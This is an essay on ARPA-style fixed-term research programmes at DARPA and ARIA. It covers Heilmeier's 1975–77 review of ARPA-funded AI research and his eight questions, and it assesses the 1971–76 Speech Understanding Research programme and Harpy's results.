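# Fixed-term, programme-manager research funding from DARPA to ARIA's Safeguarded AI

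## What an ARPA-style research programme is

An ARPA-style research programme is a block of research money with an end date and one person in charge, the programme manager. The manager is usually a scientist or engineer who has left a university or company for a few years to do the job. The manager writes the argument for what the programme should try to show, picks the teams that will do the work, and moves money between them as results come in. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, a US defence agency that has been called DARPA for most of the time since 1972. *ARPA*, a 2019 set of slides by Fuchs, lists four components of the model: programme ideas that come from below, a flexible organisation, discretion over which projects to fund, and active management once work has begun.

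### Origin and spread

President Eisenhower founded ARPA early in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the Sputnik satellite, so that the United States would not face another such technological surprise. According to *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016), the agency later contributed to the Arpanet, stealth aircraft and miniature GPS receivers, and others copied it. Fuchs dates the intelligence agencies' version, IARPA, to 2006 and the Department of Energy's, ARPA-E, to 2007. Britain legislated for its own, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), in 2022. By March 2026 it had 86 staff and 15 programmes, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). DARPA's own approach changed over the decades. According to Fuchs, the agency looked for the best people in the 1960s and put scientific merit ahead of military use. It introduced mid-term exams and measures of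 success in the 1970s, and began to place heavy emphasis on milestones, phases and accountability in the 2000s.

### One programme from start to end

*The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019) includes accounts of the job by two former DARPA managers, Larry Jackel and Jinendra Ranka. Jackel arrived in 2003 from Bell Labs and AT&T with a general brief to apply machine learning to robots, but he had no direct experience of robotics. DARPA first gave him two programmes that were about to finish, one on autonomous navigation and one on vehicle mobility. He spent six months watching field tests and asking questions, worked out what was limiting the robots, and proposed three programmes of his own.

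A new manager is not guaranteed a programme. DARPA hires people because it likes their ideas, Ranka explains, but it approves each programme separately, which can take weeks, months or even years. In the meantime, the manager often funds "seedlings", small, quick studies that provide initial evidence for the idea, and prepares answers to a standard list of questions about aims, cost and tests of success (the Heilmeier questions, named after the 1970s director who wrote them). Office directors, who each run one of DARPA's technical divisions, coach the manager through this process. The agency's director and deputy director then decide whether to approve the programme. DARPA defends leaving the decision to two people by arguing that committees that vote tend to settle for what all their members can accept.

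ARIA calls its managers Programme Directors and has them do much of this stage in public. Each director first defines an "opportunity space", which ARIA's *How we work* describes as an area that matters a great deal to society, that few people have explored, and that new talent or money could change. The director then publishes a programme thesis and invites criticism of it before seeking internal approval for the budget. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, described the process to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). He told the second cohort of directors that they probably already had strong ideas but had to come up with at least one more before pursuing them, a small precaution against becoming attached to a thesis before anyone has tested it.

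After approval, the DARPA manager spends about a month writing a public call for proposals. Bidders then have 45 to 60 days to respond, evaluation takes about two months, and contracting takes another three. Ranka puts the total at about six months, though these steps add up to closer to eight. Jackel's calls drew five to ten times as many proposals as he could fund. He had perhaps a hundred to read and found it painful to see how much work had gone into the ones he rejected. In later years, managers asked for short papers first and encouraged only the more promising bidders to submit full proposals.

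Jackel appointed a handful of government employees to read and rank the proposals with him. The director looked at the list and said how many of the top proposals the budget would cover.

A conventional grant differs at nearly all of these steps. The researcher usually picks the question, other researchers judge the application, and the funder leaves the winner largely alone. Jackel contrasts DARPA with the US National Science Foundation, where university professors review proposals and staff do not steer the work as a DARPA manager does. UKRI, Britain's largest public research funder, assessed 28,866 applications for competitive grants in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office's *Well managed risk taking key to boosting pioneering research and innovation*. Steering awards closely would probably be hard at that volume.

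DARPA consults outside experts but can overrule them. In one example it gives, an engineer claimed that a new armour would improve survival in roadside-bomb attacks by a factor of five. The experts advised against the "crazy" idea and thought a factor of two was probably the limit. DARPA funded it anyway and got a factor of ten. The agency chose this example itself, and it doesn't say how often the experts turned out to be right.

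Once work starts, the teams ("performers" at DARPA, "Creators" at ARIA) have to reach set milestones for the programme to continue. Jackel planned robot trials himself, took some of the lead researchers to one test site at Fort Carson in Colorado, and suggested ways learning could improve the machines' behaviour. He reported to senior management on each programme about once a year and otherwise ran it as he saw fit. According to Ranka, the agency director and the office director act as a board that checks a programme against the measures in the original proposal and can end it, change its direction or give it more money.

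ARIA's *Corporate Plan 2025* (2025) requires quarterly monitoring and at least one major milestone a year for each project. Directors mark a lagging project amber or red and expect a plan to fix it. The plan also says ARIA should not fund a project if nobody can define success for it. Suraj Bramhavar was the first director to launch a programme, Scaling Compute, which aims to find cheaper ways to run AI. Within six months, he concluded that two of the projects he had funded were not what he had thought, and ARIA moved to shut them down. In February 2026, ARIA doubled its investment in the programme by announcing £50 million for a follow-on laboratory where start-ups can test new AI hardware.

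ARIA does not let its oversight committees halt a project. When Allison Gardner MP asked whether the international experts who oversee ARIA's climate-cooling programme had the authority to say stop, Gur answered, "They don't." The experts see all the information about the projects and advise the chief executive, who approves the funding. They may also publish their worries without asking permission. ARIA's board has an ethics committee that works the same way, by reviewing and making recommendations.

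The manager's last task is transition, which means passing the results to someone who will use them or pay for the next stage. Ranka estimates that five or ten per cent of programmes meet their goals and reach users. He counts the others as failures only if the manager misunderstood the problem or set poor measures, because a dead end can teach something and a revised programme may succeed. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, set a stricter test when he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it is a failure if, after three or five years, no one else wants to pick up the work and it still depends on ARIA.

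After that the manager leaves. Jackel went in 2007.

### Terms of office, end dates and the life of the agency

Jackel's stay of about four years was ordinary. A DARPA manager's first contract runs for two years, and managers usually stay three to five years in total. DARPA's current recruiting page, *Program Managers*, says they typically stay less than five. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) sets out a three-year appointment with a possible two-year extension. ARIA plans to bring in a new cohort every other year as the old one leaves, whereas DARPA replaces people continuously, with turnover that one of its office directors put at 25 percent a year.

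A programme's end date is separate from its manager's. In 2016 DARPA had about 100 managers and roughly 250 active programmes, which lasted three to five years on average, and the agency moved its resources elsewhere when a programme finished. ARIA's programmes also last three to five years by default. A manager's term is about the same length, but the two usually can't finish together because the programme starts later. A manager who needs six months to find an idea, as Jackel did, and eight more to get the teams under contract has spent fourteen months before any research begins, even if approval is immediate. A four-year programme that starts then will end more than five years after the manager arrived, when most DARPA managers have already left. The gap is wider for a manager on a three-year term at ARIA.

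Programme managers serve fixed terms, so someone else has to take over their programmes when they leave. Jackel's first assignment was to take over two existing programmes. Safeguarded AI, ARIA's programme on mathematical assurance for AI systems, got a new director in 2026 after almost three years under its first. ARIA presents such handovers as intended, describing its programmes as "designed to outlive their founders".

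Neither limit applies to the agency itself. DARPA is 68 years old. ARIA's chair and chief executive have fixed terms, which end in August 2030 and February 2031, but ARIA prepares its accounts on the assumption that it will continue to operate. Parliament does limit ARIA's spending each year, but ARIA does not try to spend up to the limit. In 2025–26 it spent £152 million of an authorised £184 million. This approach removes one common reason for keeping a weak project alive, the fear of losing money left unspent at the end of the year.

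### Four levels of lock-in

Lock-in means continuing a line of work because of past commitment and not because of its present prospects. It can happen to a project, a programme, a research agenda or a whole agency. Some invented cases from robotics show the difference:

- A project is locked in when a team whose robot has failed two field tests keeps its contract because the manager chose that team and has defended it ever since.
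- A programme is locked in when every team goes on to the final phase, although a robot already on the market does the job, because the agency has promised the money.
- A research agenda is locked in when one programme on robot learning leads to a second and a third, with the same approach and the same laboratories, whatever the first one found.
- An agency is locked in when a government goes on paying for it on the strength of old triumphs, after other funders have learned to do its work better.

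Reviews and milestones apply to a project, and an end date applies to a programme. A change of manager may loosen the hold of either. The research agenda is harder to limit, because it can pass openly from one programme to the next. Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a single programme would probably not be enough to transform a field, and that a second and perhaps a third might be needed, depending on what the agency had learned. Follow-on programmes can be sensible, but they allow an agenda to continue under another name after the original programme ends on schedule.

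Programme managers can also bring agendas with them. DARPA says that quite a few of its managers worked on DARPA-funded projects earlier in their careers, and that this helps make them loyal to the agency. It could equally make them loyal to an approach, or to the laboratories where they learned it.

### The agencies' case for fixed terms

Both agencies argue that fixed terms create urgency. DARPA prints each programme manager's leaving date on their ID badge, and it calls short tenure and constant rotation the most important contributors to its continuing innovation. ARIA says the time limit forces programme directors "to cut projects that aren't working and double down on promising ...".

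The second argument is that a manager who takes over someone else's programme has, in DARPA's phrase, "no established loyalty to program ideas or performers" and so feels free to change or cut its weaker parts. DARPA adds that long-serving staff may treat an old failure as proof that something is impossible, even after new tools have made it feasible, as new radar-absorbing materials and computer-controlled flight did for stealth aircraft. Here turnover corrects the mistake of avoiding an idea for too long, rather than that of continuing weak work, but new staff who don't know about past failures could also retry a genuine dead end.

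Nearly all the evidence for these claims is testimony from the agencies' own staff, and their examples prove little. DARPA cites ALASA, a programme to launch small satellites from aircraft. The agency stopped developing the launch vehicle at the end of 2015, after tests had shown that the fuel was dangerously volatile and while commercial companies were already reducing launch costs on their own. DARPA judged the programme on its present prospects, as it should, but a volatile fuel is a good reason to stop whether or not the manager is on a fixed term. Bramhavar's two closures at ARIA are better evidence for urgency, but not for fresh eyes, since he had picked the projects himself.

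Fixed terms could also lead managers to continue or cut programmes for the wrong reasons. A manager who begins to doubt a programme's thesis with a year left has no time to start another programme, and may prefer to finish the current one. A successor may cut an inherited programme simply to make room for their own. Ranka says that managers typically don't come to DARPA to run other people's programmes and that the real excitement lies in their own.

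Fixed terms can also stop good work too soon. Gardner, who has worked under short grants, told Gur that after three years a difficult project may only just have its apparatus running, and that researchers then spend their time looking for money. Gur agreed that this was a tension, but said that parts of any thesis at the frontier will probably be out of date in three to five years, so it makes sense to work quickly towards one meaningful step and then reassess. Gardner was not reassured and said this sounded like every other short-term research environment.

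No one has resolved that disagreement with a controlled comparison. Fuchs describes large-scale causal evaluation of the ARPA model as elusive, partly because its successes are meant to be rare and may take longer to appear than the politicians who fund it can wait. The remaining option is to study programmes individually and, where one stopped or changed course, ask whether a deadline, a failed test or a new manager caused it.

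## Heilmeier's review of ARPA-funded AI research, 1975–1977

For most of the 1960s, ARPA gave large, sustained funding to a few AI laboratories, set no deadlines or tests, and let the researchers choose their own problems. George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became ARPA's director around the start of 1975, asked the laboratories what the country was getting for the money. The Heilmeier questions date from his years as director.

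### Open-ended grants in the 1960s

ARPA set up an office for computing research, the Information Processing Techniques Office, in 1962 and hired the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider to run it. In a 1991 interview, the historian Norberg and Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, discussed how Licklider's money reached Newell's group at Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon). Licklider had $300,000 left at the end of a budget year and six weeks to spend it. He asked a psychologist he knew at Carnegie to write him a letter, and a few lines about research in information processing were all the paperwork he needed. When Norberg asked what the group had done with the money, Newell said they had paid salaries and carried on with what they were doing.

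Later, ARPA agreed to pay 55 per cent of the budget of Carnegie's computation centre, so that nobody had to work out which supplies were ARPA's. Around 1968, ARPA told the group to stop sending proposals for two or three years, and Newell says they forgot how to write them.

Other centres had similar terms. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), ARPA concentrated its funding on MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, and added the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which built a robot called Shakey, in 1966. Project MAC, an MIT project on sharing one computer among many users, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, without competitive review. Licklider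 taught at MIT before he funded it, went back to run Project MAC, and returned to ARPA for a second term in 1974.

Newell saw that this broke ARPA's own habits. Its directors liked to say that programmes lasted five years, so that nobody became entrenched, but they ran AI as a "continuous baby-feeding process". Norberg replied that he had never seen the five-year rule written down. An agenda funded this way can easily become locked in, because there is no set date when someone must decide whether to keep paying for it. The money was not necessarily wasted, since the same office, working in the same way, also backed computer graphics, time-sharing and the Arpanet.

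### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, with the Vietnam War making military money on campuses unpopular, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. (Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to a law of 1973.)

The amendment changed how ARPA described AI research more than how much of it the agency funded. The National Research Council found that some military support for basic research fell quickly, but that AI funding to Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not fall much. Demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, had also made AI a formal programme with its own budget line, so he had to defend it by name. *Understanding Queries and Signals* (Nilsson, 2013) reports that until about the mid-1970s managers could soften the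 amendment's effect by emphasising applications when they described the research.

Researchers learned to do the same. In about 1972, Roberts told Newell that Carnegie had become conspicuous and that he was limiting its funding to $1.5 million a year, down from $1.8 million. But one of ARPA's programme managers had another $200,000 for work on symbolic descriptions of computers. Newell asked a colleague whether they could recast the colleague's research to fit, the first time in his life he had proposed such a deal. They did, and the relabelled project grew into a successful line of work that lasted for years.

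### What Heilmeier asked, and how the laboratories answered

Heilmeier had invented a liquid crystal display at the electronics company RCA and then overseen electronics and computing research at the Pentagon. He recalls in *DARPA Director George Heilmeier* (2007) that some of his predecessors had stopped reading ARPA orders, the documents a director signs to release money. He read every one and wrote comments on them.

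Heilmeier says the AI researchers told him that their job was to do basic research and his was to get them the money. He replied that they expected money without proposals and sent him no reports from which he could judge their progress. He wanted to know what the technology could do "now, not 20 years from now".

Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* traces the shift towards products to Heilmeier's predecessor, Stephen Lukasik. Norberg also found a 27-page critique that Licklider sent Newell in 1974, before Heilmeier took over. It told Newell what to drop from a proposal to get it approved. Heilmeier then pressed Licklider to show what AI did for defence.

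On 2 April 1975, in *Retransmission of 'Easter Message' Earlier Sent to 'Ernest'*, Licklider (1975) warned the laboratories of an accelerating tendency in ARPA's front office to "devalue basic research" in favour of solving the Defense Department's immediate problems. That spring the laboratories were gathering evidence of their usefulness. A Stanford computer file that also contains a copy of the *Easter Message* lists AI programs and who used them. NASA and the Naval Research Laboratory had software that solved difficult integrals, and General Motors had a computer-controlled arm. In May Edward Feigenbaum, who had moved to Stanford in 1965 to do AI research for ARPA, wrote a briefing on the field, *Overview of Artificial Intelligence Research* (1975), under the headings "What is it? What has it achieved? Where is it going?"

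In person, the researchers may have resisted less. Newell remembered Heilmeier calling them to Washington and lecturing them for several hours on how things were going to be, with nobody arguing back. Norberg had heard from others about a meeting at a hotel near Dulles airport where people did challenge Heilmeier, so there may have been two meetings, or people may have remembered the same one differently. Newell also believed Heilmeier had announced an end to university research, but admitted he had never seen this in writing.

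Heilmeier says ARPA kept funding the laboratories' basic research in return for their work on some near-term problems he gave them. One was to identify Morse code operators by the rhythm of their tapping, whatever the message. Another was to automate the work of Navy specialists who could spot submarines from the lines on sonar recordings. He says the groups working on these two problems were reasonably successful.

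### What he cut and what he kept

Robotics was the field most clearly harmed. The National Research Council says ARPA moved money out of robotics after a Defense Department panel reviewed its AI work, and that this hurt SRI, which had committed heavily to robots. Under Heilmeier, ARPA also declined to fund a second speech-recognition programme when the first ended. Licklider left in late 1975. Newell says Heilmeier forced him out and chose his successor, the physicist David Russell, without consulting the researchers.

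The size of any overall cut is hard to establish because the Council's tables of federal spending on AI begin in 1984, so this section has to rely on figures from single laboratories. In August 1975 ARPA told John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, that he had asked for considerably more than it had budgeted. Two days later, Russell (1975) added in *Stanford Proposal* that the final decision would have to wait for a budget review with the director.

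Carnegie's funding was better than Newell remembered. He told Norberg that it had not improved until a new head of the computing office arrived in 1979. Norberg then produced a list showing that the department had received more than $8 million for 1977 to 1979, $6 million of it from ARPA. Newell couldn't work out what the money had been for. The ARPA money comes to $2 million or $3 million a year, depending on whether the list covers three years or two, against the earlier ceiling of $1.5 million. US consumer prices rose by more than half between 1972 and 1978, so Carnegie could buy less than before with $2 million a year and more with $3 million, but neither amount looks like a collapse in funding.

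The review took up researchers' time. Newell spent several nights a week writing to Licklider over the Arpanet, often to help him make the case for AI. By his sabbatical in 1976, he had been doing this sort of work for six or seven years and said he was "black angry" because he was supposed to be doing science.

Heilmeier may also have protected the field from a less sympathetic Congress. When Norberg asked why he never mentioned information processing in his testimony to Congress, Heilmeier said that Congress would have cut it. This is hard to reconcile with his 2007 recollection that the Morse and sonar work let him tell Congress that AI was doing something useful, unless he said so only in private.

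This is fairly good evidence that newcomers find it easier to question old commitments. Licklider defended the grants, many of which he had started, while Heilmeier had no part in them and wanted reasons for them. But when Heilmeier arrived, the change was already under way and some in Congress wanted to cut funding for defence research. ARPA had mostly not set tests for its AI projects, so none had failed one.

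### The eight questions

Heilmeier and his staff agreed on a standard set of questions for every proposal, and he called it the Catechism.

| Question, in paraphrase | What it screens out | Starting or stopping |
|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Proposals with no definite aim, or with one that sounds good only in jargon | Starting |
| How do people do this today, and where does that fall short? | Work on a problem that someone has already solved well enough | Starting |
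| What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? | Old ideas under new names, and hopes with no reason behind them | Starting |
| Who cares, and what changes if you succeed? | Results that would be correct and that nobody would use | Starting |
| What are the risks? | Teams that have not thought about where the plan is most likely to break | Both |
| How much will it cost? | Budgets that grow because nobody fixed them | Stopping |
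| How long will it take? | Work that is always a few years from finishing | Stopping |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Projects that nobody could ever show to have failed | Stopping |

The wording of the questions has softened a little. Heilmeier remembers asking what difference success would make to national security, and whether the team had a plan to reduce the risks. DARPA's current official list, *The Heilmeier Catechism*, doesn't mention national security or a plan to reduce the risks. ARPA-H (2024), the American health research agency, keeps all eight questions and adds others on fair access and misuse.

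Carnegie's letter of the early 1960s would have failed nearly all of Heilmeier's questions. The first four are mostly for deciding whether to start a programme. The questions about cost and duration set limits at which funding ends automatically, and the one about exams sets dates when someone must review the results. The question about risk is useful both for deciding whether to start and for checking progress, because a team that knows where its plan is weakest also knows what to test first.

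None of the eight questions settles what happens to a team that fails its midterm exam. Heilmeier could stop such a team's funding, because ARPA could not release money without his signature. If the person in charge doesn't want to stop a project, failing the exam has no further consequence.

A manager can also use the starting questions later to decide whether to end a programme. For ALASA, DARPA's satellite launcher, cheaper commercial launches changed the answer to the question of how people launch satellites today. The starting questions matter even more for a research agenda, because when a laboratory proposes a second programme similar to its first, asking "What is new?" is the most likely way to find the repetition.

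The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes Heilmeier's term as the first prominent period in which DARPA interpreted usefulness to the armed services narrowly. A director with a broader idea of national security could ask the same eight questions, judge the answers differently, and fund different projects.

### Did ARPA cause the first AI winter?

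Popular histories often call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", when funding for AI and confidence in it fell sharply. According to Technology's Stories' *AI Evolution*, the pioneers had made promises they could not keep, and as the 1970s began ARPA "sobered up and began to cut AI funding".

These histories usually include the Lighthill report of 1973, although it was a British report about British research funding. The Science Research Council commissioned it from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI. Haigh says the council wanted grounds for withdrawing its support from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer studies of the brain, but he opposed combining them into a general science of machine intelligence. He was especially critical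 of robotics.

ARPA did not have to act on the Lighthill report, which influenced American research indirectly by prompting the Defense Department to set up a review panel. The panel included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same doubts as Lighthill. Its review preceded the cuts in robotics. Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill's report set off a wider fall in funding.

He also doubts that there was a wider fall. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. These figures measure interest and are weak evidence of funding, since anyone could join the group without a grant. Nilsson (2013) provides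 better evidence on funding. *Boomtimes* says that the amendment and the Lighthill report made life difficult for basic AI research, but that the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Nilsson calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes", although he had worked at SRI, the laboratory that suffered most from the turn against robots.

ARPA was responsible for a few hard years at some famous laboratories, a period Haigh called a "frost" in an interview with the podcast network TWiT. The people affected were also those most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches, which probably helps explain why the period is remembered as an AI winter. In a follow-up article for Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the real winter from the bursting of a government-funded bubble in expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) in the 1980s.

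### Whether the questions favour predictable work

Critics can object that a researcher who must name the final exam in advance will choose work with a predictable result. Licklider made an early form of this complaint in his Easter message, which expressed fear for the general base of science and technology that nobody could tie to a single military problem. McCarthy, for example, developed the programming language LISP in the late 1950s, before ARPA funded AI, because researchers needed a way to write programs that handled logical expressions. An honest answer to "Who cares?" in 1958 would have missed most of LISP's value, because it went on to influence languages far outside AI, including Java.

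The usual reply is that Heilmeier asked researchers to test their progress, not to guarantee success. His list includes the question "What are the risks?", which implies that some projects will fail, and the tests are meant to reveal when they do. DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, supports both sides. It took almost ten years, longer than most ARPA programmes last. But its makers could compare it with expert chemists at any point, so they could have tested it every year. Those tests would not have measured its larger legacy, a general method for building expert systems.

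The reply works best for projects like Heilmeier's favourite, in which engineers set out to build an aircraft that radar could hardly see. They accepted whatever flying performance was left and gave themselves two years. The project could have failed, but everyone knew what to measure. Heilmeier admitted that computer science was different, because its "inventions that had to be made" took longer, and he wondered whether he should have spent more time on it. The reply is weaker still where researchers disagree about what would count as a pass, as they do in alignment research.

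## The Speech Understanding Research programme, 1971–1976

The speech programme that ARPA declined to renew under Heilmeier had an end date and a final test with numerical targets, which most of the agency's AI research lacked. Lawrence Roberts, head of the computing office, started it in 1971. According to the National Research Council, he committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more. He wanted a computer that could understand connected speech, in which words run into one another, whereas the machines of the time recognised single words with pauses between them.

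### Setting the targets

Roberts went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had complained in 1969 that most people who built speech recognisers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", according to KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*.

Roberts first had in mind a system that could understand any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, to be built within three years. He put this to a study group of nine specialists chaired by Allen Newell. Bill Woods of the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a member of the group, recalled that after a couple of days of discussion they told ARPA it couldn't be done, but that a five-year effort with more reasonable objectives would be worth the risk (Science Applications, Inc., *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop*, 1975).

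Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980), list the targets that the group settled on. The system should:

- accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American, in a quiet room, through a good microphone, with slight tuning for each speaker
- handle 1,000 words, with a "highly artificial syntax" and a tightly limited task
- misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences (a sentence with a wrong word in it still passes if the computer works out the right request)
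- take no more than a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer that performs 100 million instructions a second
- be ready to demonstrate in 1976 "with a moderate chance of success".

Newell, his Carnegie Mellon colleague Raj Reddy, and Woods helped set the programme's targets, and their laboratories then won contracts to meet them. They were well placed to judge what was feasible, but they also had a reason to choose targets they could reach. The targets don't seem to have been too easy, since only one of the four systems in the final comparison clearly met them.

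### How the systems worked

The main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Lincoln Laboratory had no system in the final comparison.

The teams concluded from early experiments that sound alone would not be enough to recognise speech. People who tried to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, got about a quarter of the segments wrong, even when they were allowed to name several possibilities. When they could also use a computer to find words that fitted their partial readings, and consider what made sense, they identified 96 per cent of the words. All the teams therefore combined acoustic analysis with knowledge of vocabulary, grammar and subject matter, but they did so in different ways.

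Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's main effort, split this knowledge among independent programs that communicated through a shared store, the "blackboard". One program might post "till" and "tell" as candidates for the first word of a sentence, and "rings" and "brings" for the last. Other programs combined these candidates into phrases and rated them, and a scheduler ran whichever program looked most useful next. BBN's system, HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), was similar, but its parts called one another directly. SRI's researchers were more interested in meaning and conversation.

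Carnegie Mellon's other system, Harpy, was simpler. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes how his group built a series of "throw-away" systems to learn from, because it faced between a million and a hundred million possible designs. Hearsay-I, from 1972, was fast but got 69 per cent of sentences wrong on average. Dragon, which James Baker built in 1974, put every allowed sentence into a single network and searched all the paths through it. It cut the error rate to 51 per cent but ran five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre and Reddy's Harpy kept Dragon's network but searched only the promising parts.

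Most of the work happened before anyone spoke:

1. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words in which every path from start to finish was an allowed sentence. In a toy version, "please help me" and "please show us everything" are both paths.
2. The compiler replaced each word with a smaller network of the ways people pronounce it.
3. It adjusted the joins, because sounds change where words meet.

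The finished network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 nodes, each standing for one speech sound, and took 13 hours to compile. When someone spoke, Harpy carried out a "beam search":

1. It cut the recording into short segments.
2. Taking the segments in order, it extended each surviving path to the nodes that could come next, and scored how well each node matched the segment.
3. Where several paths reached the same node, it kept only the best.
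4. It dropped every path whose total score fell too far below the leader's, and moved on to the next segment.
5. At the end, the best complete path was its answer.

The score of node n after segment i is S_i(n) = m_i(n) + max S_(i−1)(p), where m_i(n) measures how well the segment matches the node and the maximum is over the nodes p that lead to n and were kept after the previous segment. Harpy kept a node only if its score was within a fixed margin of the best, so it kept more paths where the sound was ambiguous than where it was clear. It typically had to match only about 3 per cent of the network, and it could keep the correct path despite a few badly pronounced sounds.

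### Results against the targets

These are the results from September 1976, when the programme officially ended. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows to come next.

| | Target | Harpy | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many | 3 men, 2 women | 1 man | 3 men | 1 man |
| Test sentences | Not set | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
| Tuning per speaker | Slight | 20–30 sentences | 20–30 sentences | None | None |
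| Vocabulary | 1,000 | 1,011 | 1,011 | 1,097 | 1,000 |
| Branching factor | Not set | 33 | 33 and 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% | 9% and 26% | 56% | 76% |
| Million instructions per second of speech | About 300 | 28 | 85 | 500 | 92 |

Harpy used about a tenth of the computing it was allowed. It still took 80 seconds to process each second of speech, because Carnegie Mellon's computer was much slower than the one the study group had assumed.

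*Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary, puts Harpy's sentence accuracy at 91 per cent. The difference from 95 per cent presumably consists of sentences in which Harpy got a word wrong but the request right. Harpy's score is unlikely to be due to luck, because it misunderstood about nine of the 184 test sentences, and a system with a true error rate of 10 per cent would be expected to misunderstand about 18. Hearsay-II's error rate of 9 per cent is much less reliable, because it represents only two sentences out of 22, and a third mistake would have put the system over the limit. Reddy gives Hearsay-II's error rate as 16 per cent on about 100 sentences from its training data.

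The SRI and SDC results are confusing because the two had been working on a joint system. The National Research Council says that nobody ever tested that system, but Erman and colleagues give scores for SDC. They explain that they left SRI out because its system had only run with a simulated word recogniser.

### Did Harpy pass?

Reddy called the programme one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. Other researchers, including some of ARPA's own managers, thought it had failed. The National Research Council traces the dispute to the start of the programme, when ARPA had not fully worked out how to test the systems.

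The main difficulty was the grammar. At each point in a sentence, Harpy had an average of 33 words to choose from and HWIM had 196. The study group had allowed an artificial grammar without saying how restrictive it could be, so Carnegie Mellon broke no rule. But the vocabulary size everyone quoted, 1,000 words, is a poor guide to how hard a task is. In one trial on 34 sentences, Hearsay-II misunderstood 12 per cent with the full vocabulary and a tight grammar, and 21 per cent with only 250 words and a looser grammar. Researchers at IBM later called vocabulary size by itself "practically useless" as a measure of difficulty, and proposed one based on how uncertain the next word is.

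A common task would have settled much of this. The study group had asked for public data in 1971 so that outsiders could compare systems. In 1975 Major Carlstrom, who was then running the programme, tried to make the teams share a second task, but dropped the idea when the budget was cut by 20 per cent. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II ran on the same task with the same sentences. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, accepted that Harpy was faster and more accurate.

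Harpy met the programme's written terms, but these did not test whether its method would work for less constrained speech. The network grew very large as the language became more complex, and its designers had to find a way to express each new kind of knowledge as part of the network.

### Why ARPA did not fund a second programme

ARPA had largely settled the next year's budget before it saw the results. In November 1975, ten months before the final tests, Carlstrom told the workshop that the 1977 budget was "already on the books" and that ARPA would be unable to fund speech research at the old level. He was more hopeful about 1978.

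By then Roberts had left the agency. Licklider, who had sat on the study group, had handed the programme to Carlstrom about a year earlier, and Carlstrom admitted that he had known practically nothing about speech when he took over. He became the programme's advocate, although newcomers are supposed to find it easier to cut inherited work. He handed out the teams' recommendations for a follow-on and offered to travel anywhere to discuss joint funding with other agencies. The scepticism came from above him and from the intended users. Bruno Beek, who managed research at the Rome Air Development Center, told the meeting that he had been unable to find applications for the work and could not justify it.

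ARPA had also made incompatible demands, telling the teams to make their tasks more relevant to defence while pressing them to adopt a common one. Carlstrom conceded that he had tried to turn people in too many directions at once. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". From a military point of view that was probably fair, since a computer could take minutes to process one sentence.

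Carlstrom suggested that ARPA might save part of the work by moving research on understanding language to a separate budget. He said this research had needed to pass as speech research to get money, but could soon be funded in its own right.

### What happened to the teams and their methods

SRI's last contract, worth $307,710, ended on 14 October 1976, according to a report by Walker, Paxton and colleagues. Work on the Hearsay-II speech system stopped at the end of that year, although its final set of programs dated only from August. When its four main designers published their full account in 1980, each was at a different institution, and only Reddy was still at Carnegie Mellon.

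Their ideas lasted longer. Other researchers used the blackboard to interpret images and to work out protein structures from crystals, and beam search became a standard method in speech recognition.

The biggest advance came from outside the programme, from a group at IBM led by Frederick Jelinek and working without ARPA money. The group treated recognition as a problem in probability. For a recorded sound A, its system looked for the sequence of words W that made P(W) × P(A|W) largest, where P(W) is the probability of the words and P(A|W) is the probability of the sound if someone says those words. The computer estimated these probabilities from large amounts of recorded speech and text. In one comparison that Jelinek recalled, accuracy rose from 35 to 75 per cent when estimates from data replaced the experts' own. The group also tried its methods on the task that Carnegie Mellon had used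 to meet ARPA's targets.

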